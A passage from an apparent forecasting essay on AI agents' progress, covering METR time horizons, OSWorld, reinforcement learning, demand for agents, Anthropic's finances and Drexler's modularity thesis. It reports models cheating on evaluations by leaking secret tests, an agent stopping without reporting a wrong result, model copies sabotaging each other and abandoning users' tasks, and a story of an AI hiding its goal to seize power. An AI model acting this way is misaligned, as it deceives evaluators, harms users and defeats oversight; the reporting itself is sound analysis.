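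METR responded by building longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the new results on 20 November 2026. According to the summary in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold in a year. A working week is about 40 hours, which Cotra had put at the optimistic end of her range.

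| Model | METR's figure published | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | March 2025 | 2 seconds | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | spring 2025 | 50 minutes | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
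| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) | Metavert |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

The trend is more reliable than any single row. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

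A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on how long it takes a human. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This accounts for part of the models' rapid progress up to 30 minutes. Difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks, and the models have kept improving on those too.

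### Successes that did not count

METR checks successful runs for cheating, which it defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. Software flags suspicious runs and several people review them. Cheating changes the results of most models only modestly, but it made the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost meaningless. When METR (2026) tested that model before its release in June, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

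METR said the horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), reported estimates from 11.3 hours to 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks), with uncertainty ranging from 5 to 11,400 hours. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's summary before publication, which makes such an unflattering finding a little more credible.

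This kind of cheating is easy to understand in models trained on checkable results, because the training rewards any trick that passes the check. METR noted that the wording of prompts in the harness can also affect how often it happens. Whether a model that cheats cares about its score is a separate question that needs experiments designed to test it.

### Weaker where nobody can write the check

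METR's tasks, like those used in reinforcement learning, are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and can mostly be scored by a program. METR's measure is therefore strongest on the kind of work that the training covers best. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that showed faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify automatically.

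In its November update, METR tried some tasks whose results can't be easily verified. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The newest models were improving, though. METR graded Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

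The gap is larger in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had released on tasks their own staff gave to AI. He compared the length of task that models completed 80% of the time with the length their general benchmark scores would predict on METR's scale. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI's tasks and 41 times too long for Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the same method predicted 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

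Naam compared the results with an extrapolation from other benchmarks, not with METR's direct measurements, and some of the tasks that staff give an AI may be impossible for anyone. But a great many of the tasks would have to be impossible to explain the gap between a day and ten minutes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. Epoch AI gave six models, including the top two on its own capabilities index, some of its employees' real work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. So the agents can finish very long tasks if somebody can define exactly what counts as finished.

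### Clicking through a desktop

*OSWorld*, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced in April 2024, is the standard test of computer use. It has 369 tasks in real software, such as editing a spreadsheet, changing a browser setting or moving data from one program to another. Each task starts with the computer in a prepared state, and a script checks its state at the end. People completed about 72% of the tasks, while the best model at the time completed about 12%.

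Working from screenshots alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% in October 2024, and 22% when allowed more steps. The model behind Operator reached 38.1% three months later. After the benchmark's maintainers repaired some faulty tasks in the summer of 2025, Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, and OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Models went from a sixth of the human score to slightly above it in about two years.

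Researchers have since moved to a successor, OSWorld 2.0. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported that by August 2026 Simular's agent Sai had reached 73%, against 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The human score of 72% was measured on the original OSWorld tasks, so it can't be used to judge these results. Cross concluded that about three-quarters of such tasks could run without human intervention, with people handling the exceptions. That would follow if the agent reliably reported which tasks it had failed, but in the earlier invoice example, the agent that added up the hidden invoices saved its file and stopped, just as the agent with the correct total did.

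### One system for unrelated skills

By the test set out earlier, Drexler would have been wrong if one model trained by reinforcement learning on many unrelated tasks outperformed specialists at a comparable cost. OpenAI published something close to this test in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It built a specialist from o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The specialist had extra training in programming and followed a strategy that engineers had written for the contest, which was to split each problem into parts, generate thousands of candidate programs, group those that behaved alike and choose which to submit. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. The later o3 model, with no strategy written for the contest, scored about 396, enough for a gold medal, under the same limit of 50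 submissions per problem. During training, o3 had also learned to write a slow but simple program and use it to check the answers of its faster one.

o3 was newer and OpenAI had trained it more heavily, so the comparison isn't like for like. But the result is what Drexler's critics predicted when they said training finds better ways to divide a problem than engineers do. The same model could also hold a conversation, solve mathematics problems, search the web and interpret photographs.

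*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) shows how diverse this training became. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 difficult prompts for agents, and combined training in reasoning, tool use and helpfulness in a single stage of reinforcement learning. It did this partly to stop the model from losing one skill while practising another, a common failure when researchers had trained models on one kind of task after another.

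Before the final reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek trained separate specialists from the same pretrained model in fields such as mathematics, programming and web search, and used their outputs as training examples for the general model. The general model came out slightly worse than the specialists, but the final stage closed most of the gap. Specialists can therefore still be a good way to produce a generalist, which gives some support to Drexler's view of how development works, although customers receive only the generalist.

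Drexler's example was witty conversation and skilful driving, and his expectation has proved more accurate for driving. Developers of driverless taxis train models specifically for the road rather than using the language models that write software. A car has to react in a fraction of a second using its onboard computer, and a mistake can kill someone, so a large general model that takes several seconds to answer is of little use for driving.

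He was wrong about the claim itself, at least for work done on a computer. In 2019, conversation, mathematics, programming and clicking through spreadsheets seemed to need different inputs, outputs and objectives. A language model can handle them all by taking in text and images and producing text, and the objective can be whatever a checking program or a human rater measures. He was right to doubt that reinforcement learning could do this by itself, because the successful systems were first trained on a large part of the internet.

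### What practice adds to prediction

A remaining question is how much of the ability the pretrained models already had. Barak's figure of 99.9% for the predictor's share of the computing is now out of date. DeepSeek said that turning its pretrained model into R1 cost $294,000, about 5% of the roughly $5.6 million that the pretrained model cost. In July 2025 xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model at the scale of pretraining. Researchers have since compared the same models before and after reinforcement learning, which is more informative than comparing shares of computing.

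The best-known comparison is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yue, Chen and colleagues. They tested pretrained models and their reinforcement-trained versions on the same problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with many attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

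With one attempt per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the pretrained models. As the number of attempts grew, the pretrained models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The researchers read some of the reasoning to rule out lucky guesses, and found at least one sound solution for most of the hardest problems. In these experiments, training made the model reliably use methods it already used occasionally, but also eliminated some rare methods that worked. Janus had seen a similar narrowing in text-davinci-002.

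*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li and colleagues, gives Barak even stronger support. They trained a mathematical version of Alibaba's Qwen model with rewards for correct answers, and its score on a standard test rose by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training seems to have strengthened a habit the model already had, writing out its reasoning as computer code, which happened to help it. The effect mostly failed to appear in models from other families, so it reflects Qwen as well as reinforcement learning, which is a reason for caution about the many experiments that used only Qwen.

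The evidence for Gwern's view comes from longer training and from tasks that pretraining covers badly. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original failed however many attempts it had. The gains tended to be largest on tasks where the original was weakest. But the original's developers had already trained it on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, so it had some of the results of earlier reinforcement learning and was not a plain predictor.

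A cleaner test is to invent skills that no text on the internet can have taught. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues made up operations on strings of letters, taught a model each one separately, and then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model went on to solve problems that combined more than two, which it had never practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue built an artificial world of reasoning problems so that they knew exactly what the model had seen. Reinforcement learning added new ability when the problems were just beyond what the model could already do. For unfamiliar settings, it worked only if pretraining had included some of the material,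 though as little as 1% was enough.

These results are more compatible than their titles suggest. If a model already succeeds occasionally, practice mostly makes it succeed more reliably. If it has the parts of a skill but can't yet combine them, it can learn to do so through practice. If it lacks even the parts, every attempt fails, as in the group of eight failures, and there is no success to reinforce.

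Nearly all of this concerns single answers, but agents need hundreds of correct steps in a row. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Golubev and colleagues started from a general Qwen model with 72 billion weights and tested it on real bugs from open-source software, the kind of work that agents are sold for. It fixed 20% of them after training to imitate its own successful attempts, and 39% after reinforcement learning. The test counted one attempt per bug, so it can't show whether the earlier model would have fixed the additional bugs with more attempts.

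The distinction between drawing out an ability and adding one matters less over a long task. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will finish the job about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 99%, it will finish more than a third of the time. Someone who looked only at single steps would say that training had drawn out an ability the model already had. But before training, the model would almost certainly fail in all of the 256 attempts that researchers typically allow, and a customer would say that it can't do the job. The calculation exaggerates the effect because real agents can sometimes notice and repair a bad step, but reinforcement learning also strengthens those habits.

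The speed of progress since 2024 is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put the more recent figure at about three and a half months and linked the change to the growth of reinforcement learning. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a large part of the computing budget, but METR's figures showed none by November 2026. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that a great expansion of reinforcement learning might raise time horizons to eight hours by that August. Instead, the doubling time had shortened from about 210 days to 135, which he considered somewhat faster progress but not a very large jump. Models also gained better tools and harnesses and reasoned for longer over the same period,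 so the trend can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

Barak was right that most of an agent's knowledge comes from pretraining. No one has produced a useful computer agent by reinforcement learning from nothing, and Gwern never expected anyone to. But Barak's picture of thin layers around a predictor understates what reinforcement learning added. Pretrained models could already write a correct line of code, but they couldn't work unsupervised for hours to fix a faulty program. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of that change. Its contribution is hardest to measure in the strongest agents, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the underlying pretrained models, so outsiders can't compare them with the finished agents.

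## Whether demand brought the agents about

Reinforcement learning made language models able to work for hours, but companies still had to decide that this was worth paying for. Gwern's explanation is that customers want results rather than advice. Three other causes would have produced much the same agents. AI developers may have aimed at agents from the start, whatever customers wanted. Agents may have been the easiest next gain once reinforcement learning worked on tasks with checkable results. Or the laboratories may have wanted agents to speed up their own research. These causes can work together, but they lead to different expectations about timing, fields and money.

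| Main cause | When agents should appear | Which work should come first | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer demand | People try to build them too early, and use takes off once the models are good enough | Work that customers already pay a lot for | Customers |
| Developers' own aims | On the laboratories' schedule, even if sales are poor | Whatever the developers chose in advance | Investors |
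| Easy gains from training | Soon after the training method works, in late 2024 | Work a program can check, even if nobody pays for it | Anyone |
| Faster AI research | Inside the laboratories, well before anywhere else | Programming and experiments for AI research | The laboratories themselves |

Programming fits every row of the table because it is expensive work, a program can test the result, Anthropic had chosen it in advance, and AI laboratories need a lot of it. The success of coding agents is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation. The early failures and the accounts are more useful evidence.

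### Agents that went round in circles

In the spring of 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, programmers outside the company started building agents on top of it. The best known was AutoGPT, a free program that gave the model a goal, asked it for a list of tasks, then prompted it repeatedly to work through them. On GitHub, a code-sharing site where users can star projects they like, AutoGPT collected 44,000 stars in seven days, according to *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023). It passed 100,000 on 21 April, less than a month after its launch, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*.

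The results were poor. Users announced that AutoGPT had built them whole websites, one in under three minutes, but New Atlas' *The insane promise* pointed out that such a site might be only a contact form on a coloured background. One developer told Fast Company Middle East that the agents got confused and couldn't tell that they were repeating themselves. Chatterjee's *You Shouldn’t Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why* reported the same complaint from others who had hoped to use AutoGPT in real products. Chen wrote in *Exploring Autonomous Agents* that the agents' ability to plan had advanced further than their ability to act reliably.

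Outside programmers tried to turn a text predictor into an agent without waiting for a laboratory to train one, and this is the best early evidence for Gwern's argument. Neither easy training gains nor the laboratories' own research would have caused that rush. But giving a project a star is free, so the 100,000 stars measure curiosity, and nobody knows how many of those people would have paid. The agents' poor results don't count against Gwern, because his argument applied only if agents were not considerably worse than tools.

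### What the laboratories said they were building

The laboratories were also working towards agents before they had much evidence that anyone would pay for them. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) described a browser agent that could go to the web "to perform tasks for you", but OpenAI released it only as a research preview for American subscribers to its Pro plan. The accompanying announcement, *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), traced the underlying model to years of earlier research and called it a universal interface to the digital world. The Wall Street Journal (2026) reported that Anthropic, too, had a long-standing plan to make its models very good first at writing code and then at "tooling", which means using different kinds of software with little human help.

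Such plans support the second explanation, but they don't rule out demand, because a company can plan for customers it does not have yet. When Operator came out, many people already expected agents to be the "killer app" of generative AI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, noted that investors were as excited as users, and that Microsoft and xAI both advertised 2025 as the start of an age of agents. Such announcements are poor evidence of motive, since nearly every company claims to be making what its customers want. Comparing what the companies promised with what people later bought gives better evidence.

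### Whether agents joined the workforce in 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world, such as filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, spoke of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

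A year later the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, wrote that none of this had happened and that nobody had produced the equivalent of Claude Code or Codex for other kinds of work. ChatGPT agent, which had replaced Operator in July, once spent fourteen minutes trying to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. The critic Gary Marcus told Newport that the companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools" and that language models would never deliver what the companies had promised. Newport also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought the industry had been overpredicting and preferred the phrase "Decade of the Agent".

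Newport was right about the hotel rooms and the trillions, but he was too hard on the year as a whole. This was partly because he credited the coding agents to "previous years", although Claude Code and Codex both came out in 2025. By November, Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $1 billion, according to the investment site InterCapital. Cursor, a programming tool that runs on models from Anthropic and others, reached the same level that month, according to *How Claude Code Is Reshaping Software—and Anthropic*. Altman had written only that the first agents "may" join the workforce, and they did join it at software companies.

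In October 2025 Karpathy called agents "slop", but two months later he called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession", as the podcaster Robert Wiblin (2026) recounts. People who had never written software were also starting to use Claude Code. The Wall Street Journal described one who had it watch tomato plants grow through a webcam. Anthropic's staff saw how many non-programmers were trying the product and used Claude Code to build Cowork, a version with an ordinary graphical interface, in about ten days. This is much better evidence of demand than a launch announcement, because Anthropic was responding to a use that customers had found and it had not designed the product for.

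Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026. People adopted it faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage, according to the company's share prospectus, as quoted in Rijo's (2026) *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Cowork still had obvious weaknesses. Fortune (2026) reported that month that Anthropic had to add protection against deleting files after a user lost some by accident.

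In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that he had wanted for years to make his newsletter's archive searchable. He had asked successive versions of Claude to help, but each time he ran into some obstacle and gave up. In January 2026 Cowork copied the archive, installed the software and built the search page in under an hour. Clark has an interest in making Anthropic's products look good, but in this small example his demand stayed the same while the tools improved, whereas the two usually change together.

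### Why programmers got them first

If ability decided when people got useful agents, it may also have decided who got them first. Demand alone doesn't explain the order well. Companies pay lawyers, accountants and management consultants a great deal, so an agent that finished their work should have sold about as well as one that finished a programmer's. But training focused on tasks whose results could be checked, and it led to large sales only where there were also customers for the work. A program can test code in seconds, but nobody can write a similar test for good legal advice. Reinforcement learning also made models very good at school mathematics contests in 2024, before the coding agents appeared, although hardly anybody pays for the answers.

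A rival explanation for the head start is that coding agents are easier to adopt. A programmer can install one in an afternoon, try it on a copy of the program and throw away the result. An agent that handles insurance claims needs the insurer's records, the customer's cooperation and perhaps a regulator's permission. One reader of Newport's essay suggested that coding agents are also easier to build, because the problems have more structure, and more profitable, because executives can use them to cut staff, whereas an agent that buys airline tickets mostly helps consumers. Some of the delay in other fields may therefore come from how organisations work, and better training would not remove that part.

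Judging by Anthropic's figures, the gap still seems to have been wide in the autumn of 2026. Employers paid less than $75 a month on average for each user of its business product who didn't write code, according to Rijo. A few of these users may have handed over whole projects, but most seem to have asked questions and delegated an occasional job. Wiblin, who reviewed the evidence in July, described a real café and a real shop where AI managers had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He still counted such messy work among the main gaps in what models could do, and he considered the reason for the gap one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AI.

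### Who has paid

Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026, as American companies must before selling shares to the public. In the first half of that year it had revenue of $16.3 billion and operating expenses of about $17 billion, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). A year earlier it had revenue of $1.16 billion and an operating loss of $2.14 billion, which implies operating expenses of $3.3 billion. Customers therefore covered about 35% of operating expenses in the first half of 2025, when Claude Code was new, and about 96% in the first half of 2026.

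So investors paid for most of the early development, as the second explanation predicts, and customers took over the funding once the agents worked. The investors presumably expected those customers, so expected demand was part of the cause even in the years when there was little actual demand, though the investors could have been wrong.

Anthropic has grown very quickly since then. It took in nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). In 2026 it took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

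These totals include chat as well as agents. Claude Code had reached annualised revenue of $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to InterCapital. Anthropic's total was $9 billion in January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and higher by February, so Claude Code accounted for roughly a quarter at most. The true share for agents was higher, because companies such as Cursor buy access to Claude and build their own agents on it, but it can't be calculated from the published figures. Charges based on use made up 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen. This is consistent with heavy use of agents, since an agent that works all afternoon runs up a much bigger bill than a few questions do. But large numbers of short chats, such as those handled by a retailer's customer service chatbot, could also produce high usage charges.

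Businesses accounted for more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, and by the end of September more than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous year. But the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Fried (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year. In the third quarter that spending, which may not all have been on agents, came to less than 0.1% of their total expenses.

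Some customers have also objected to the price. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* described companies whose bills went from nothing to $10 million because individual developers could use as much as they liked. Another analyst said Uber had supposedly decided it was paying far too much. Some organisations have cut back because of the cost, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*.

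Gwern's argument does not account for this problem. The programmer who wants the result is often not the person who pays for it, so heavy use can show that employees like agents without showing that employers think they are worth the money. Only continued payment shows that, and so far most employers seem to have kept paying. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed this largely to disappointing models and strong competition from OpenAI. Customers who leave one company's agent for a better one are still buying agents. Anthropic has also told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 does a task for about 40% less than the model before it. The Morningstar analyst who mentioned Uber expects the industry to start charging for each completed task, which would mean selling results directly.

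### The laboratory as its own customer

The best figures on the fourth explanation come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, Claude wrote a few per cent of the code added to the company's own software. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. The amount of code each engineer added per day was level from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times as much by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

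If the laboratories had built agents mainly for their own use, AI should have been writing a large share of their code before outsiders got the product. At Anthropic that share was tiny, and use inside and outside the company grew together. This is one company's record, and a laboratory may well have hoped for faster research long before it got any. But it is hard to see how a benefit that had barely begun could have covered most of the cost of the first agents.

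AI developers now have a much stronger motive to automate their own research. In July 2025 an OpenAI researcher whose team had used its latest agent to train a better version of itself wrote that they were working hard to automate their own job. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", so that AI develops its own successors, and he notes the company's claim that its business will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. A laboratory needs agents that can run experiments for three weeks, while a shop that wants a bug fixed does not. Developers could therefore build agents for their own research that handle longer and more open-ended tasks than most customers would ask for. Franzen reports that Anthropic's stated aim is to give Claude increasingly open-ended assignments and eventually to run millions of copies at once.

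Gwern could fairly reply that a laboratory is also a user that wants results. His explanation would then include part of the fourth, but with the demand coming from the laboratory itself. A company that sells agents and also depends on them to stay ahead has a reason to keep improving them even when outside customers are satisfied.

### What Gwern's account leaves out

Early attempts at agents failed, then models improved, and then agents came into mass use. Gwern's argument implies this order if agents start out considerably worse than tools. But that condition also makes the argument hard to refute. Whenever chat outsells agents in some field, a defender can reply that the agents there must still be considerably worse. Gwern did not say how much worse agents must be for people to prefer tools, so the years in which people stuck with chatbots hardly count against his argument.

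Gwern's argument from demand is incomplete, because wanting agents did not make them work. People already wanted agents that could finish a job in 2023, but the programs they got were stuck repeating steps. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks explains far better why useful agents arrived in 2025 and why they began with code. One could not have predicted from Gwern's argument that programmers would get useful agents long before travellers did.

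The second is that customers' payments have since begun to fund training. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, and revenue from customers covered almost all of its costs. Demand had little influence on how good the agents of 2023 were, but customers now pay for much of the computing used to develop the next ones.

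Without paying customers, the laboratories would probably still have built coding agents, because the training suited coding and their own engineers could use the agents. But they could hardly have kept funding them on this scale. Demand therefore explains most of the growth since 2025 but little about when the agents appeared. Office work will be a fairer test of Gwern's claim about what people want, if agents become as reliable there as they are in programming and people can still choose to ask for advice instead. That choice is becoming harder to observe, because in September 2026 Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat application, so users can ask a question and hand over the whole job in the same conversation.

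## One general model or many specialised parts

Drexler expected advanced AI to be modular, with many parts that each do something limited. Most agents on sale run on a few large general models, but a single request may start hundreds of copies of a model to do different jobs. People have cited these products as evidence both for and against his prediction, partly because "modular" can mean three things.

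In the Lisbon trip example, the parts could be specialists. One company might train a model on fares and another might train one on entry rules, and neither model could do the other's job. Alternatively, one general model could fill every role. The harness would prompt it to look for flights in one session and to check the total cost in another, using the same weights both times. The parts could also be identical copies that divide up a job to save time, such as twenty sessions that each look at the hotels in one district, with no information about the other nineteen sessions.

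These arrangements limit different things. A model specialised for searching fares can't do much else. A general model assigned to search fares keeps all its abilities, and only its instructions, tools and permissions restrict it to that task. Dividing a job among copies of a model limits only what each copy has seen. Drexler's safety arguments rely on all of these limits, so a system that is modular in just one of these ways can still lack much of the protection he described.

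General models have mostly displaced specialised ones in work done on a computer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), one model helped engineers move software to new systems, designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Anthropic sells this model as two products with different limits. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos is for approved organisations that work in those fields.

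### Millions of AIs or a handful

Drexler's report had suggested that developers would train a separate system for each kind of task. In 2023, when GPT-4 was new, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, pointed out that they were training foundation models instead. These are large models that learn from very broad data and that developers then adapt to many jobs. Barnett didn't blame Drexler much for missing this, because the report came out two months before GPT-2. He thought the services model needed an update, but still credited Drexler with expecting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit.

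One commenter thought Drexler deserved no such credit, because nobody had disputed that there would be millions of systems. Yudkowsky had always assumed that an AGI would copy itself, and in his scenarios the copies coordinate so well that they are better described as one agent than as a society. The commenter thought the important question was whether the systems would differ from each other. The copies of ChatGPT had the same weights and knowledge and nearly the same values, and they all changed together when OpenAI upgraded the model. AI could have become a market in components, like much of the software industry, but instead there were three big laboratories with three big models.

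The commenter thought a story Yudkowsky posted on Facebook in 2017 was the better forecast. In it, a company keeps improving its research AI and patching each sign of trouble, until the system learns to conceal a goal of its own and takes over the world. Barnett replied that people already knew in 2017 that neural networks were hard to interpret, and that the rest still looked unrealistic or speculative. Nobody had seen an AI that secretly schemes emerge in a real training run. He accepted that GPT-4 was general and not very modular, but said it was also a bounded service, the kind of system Drexler had written about. A human assistant can be a generalist too, but human work is still divided into specialised jobs.

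The commenter suggested that they make forecasts and look again in two years. More than three years later, the commenter has the better record on the models. A few laboratories still supply the general models that most agents use, and they have turned those models from chat services into agents, as the commenter expected. This is evidence against specialisation, but it doesn't establish that copies of a model act as one. Most of Yudkowsky's story concerns what goes on inside the system, which can't be inferred from the number of laboratories.

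The commenter also doubted that copies of a model would split into factions, because different prompts would probably not be enough to set them against each other. In a later experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of the same model access to one program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language, without telling it about the others. The copies soon started to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept killing rival processes, and disguised their own code as a competitor's.

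Different prompts were therefore enough to make identical models fight. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, whereas 98% of the 120 runs with the more recent Mythos 5 ended in a truce. So the commenter's view looks more plausible for the stronger model, but a truce did not always give users what they asked for. In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the copies held a contest to see which language ran the program fastest, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set.

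### Drexler's own verdict

Drexler thinks his framework anticipated the direction AI has taken. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026), he wrote that systems with many components had become dominant and that orchestration, the work of coordinating them, had become central. He described the state of the art as "a pool of resources, not a creature", with models copied across machines and placed in thousands of different roles.

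The evidence he cites is thin. To support the claim about dominance, he quotes one sentence in a footnote. It comes from a Berkeley AI research post of February 2024, according to which the best results increasingly come from compound systems and "not just monolithic models". That sentence describes a trend and was published seven months before o1, so it isn't evidence about the agents trained since then. The rest of the footnote cites two of Drexler's own essays.

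"Compound" is also too broad a word to settle the argument. It covers a single general model with a search engine attached, and therefore every agent in a harness. Gwern's agents would be compound too, and Yudkowsky's might be. If the word fits every outcome that anyone expected, the success of compound systems can't favour Drexler. He also wrote that the project was not an exercise in prediction, which makes it harder to credit him with a prediction. At the end of the essay, he explained that Claude had identified and summarised its core ideas and that he had steered and edited the result. Claude also writes software and proves theorems, so his way of working is an example of one general model in many roles.

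Drexler has a better case if modularity means roles. Anthropic's researchers wrote in August 2026 that true multi-agent systems were "still in their infancy", which suggests that such systems were not yet dominant. But the researchers also observed that agents struggled to deal with each other as long-lived peers and worked together efficiently when each could treat another as a tool, with a defined request and a defined result. Such an exchange is very close to what Drexler meant by a service.

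### How a thousand copies proved a theorem

The best-documented large team of AI agents so far formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, including the ones a mathematician would skip. Dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days in August 2026, using the programming language Lean, and Anthropic announced the result the following month.

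Their early attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of what the others had done and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this by moving them to Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's key idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs.

An agent typically began by posting a statement that the proof would need. Other agents usually checked that the statement was true as written before anyone worked on it. If it was too hard to prove directly, an agent split it into smaller statements, and the platform showed everyone which pieces were ready to work on. An agent then wrote a proof, which Lean accepted or rejected. Each statement also had a plain-language description so that agents could find and reuse results. By the end, the agents had proved about 29,500 theorems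 that the final proof uses, in 13 million lines of code.

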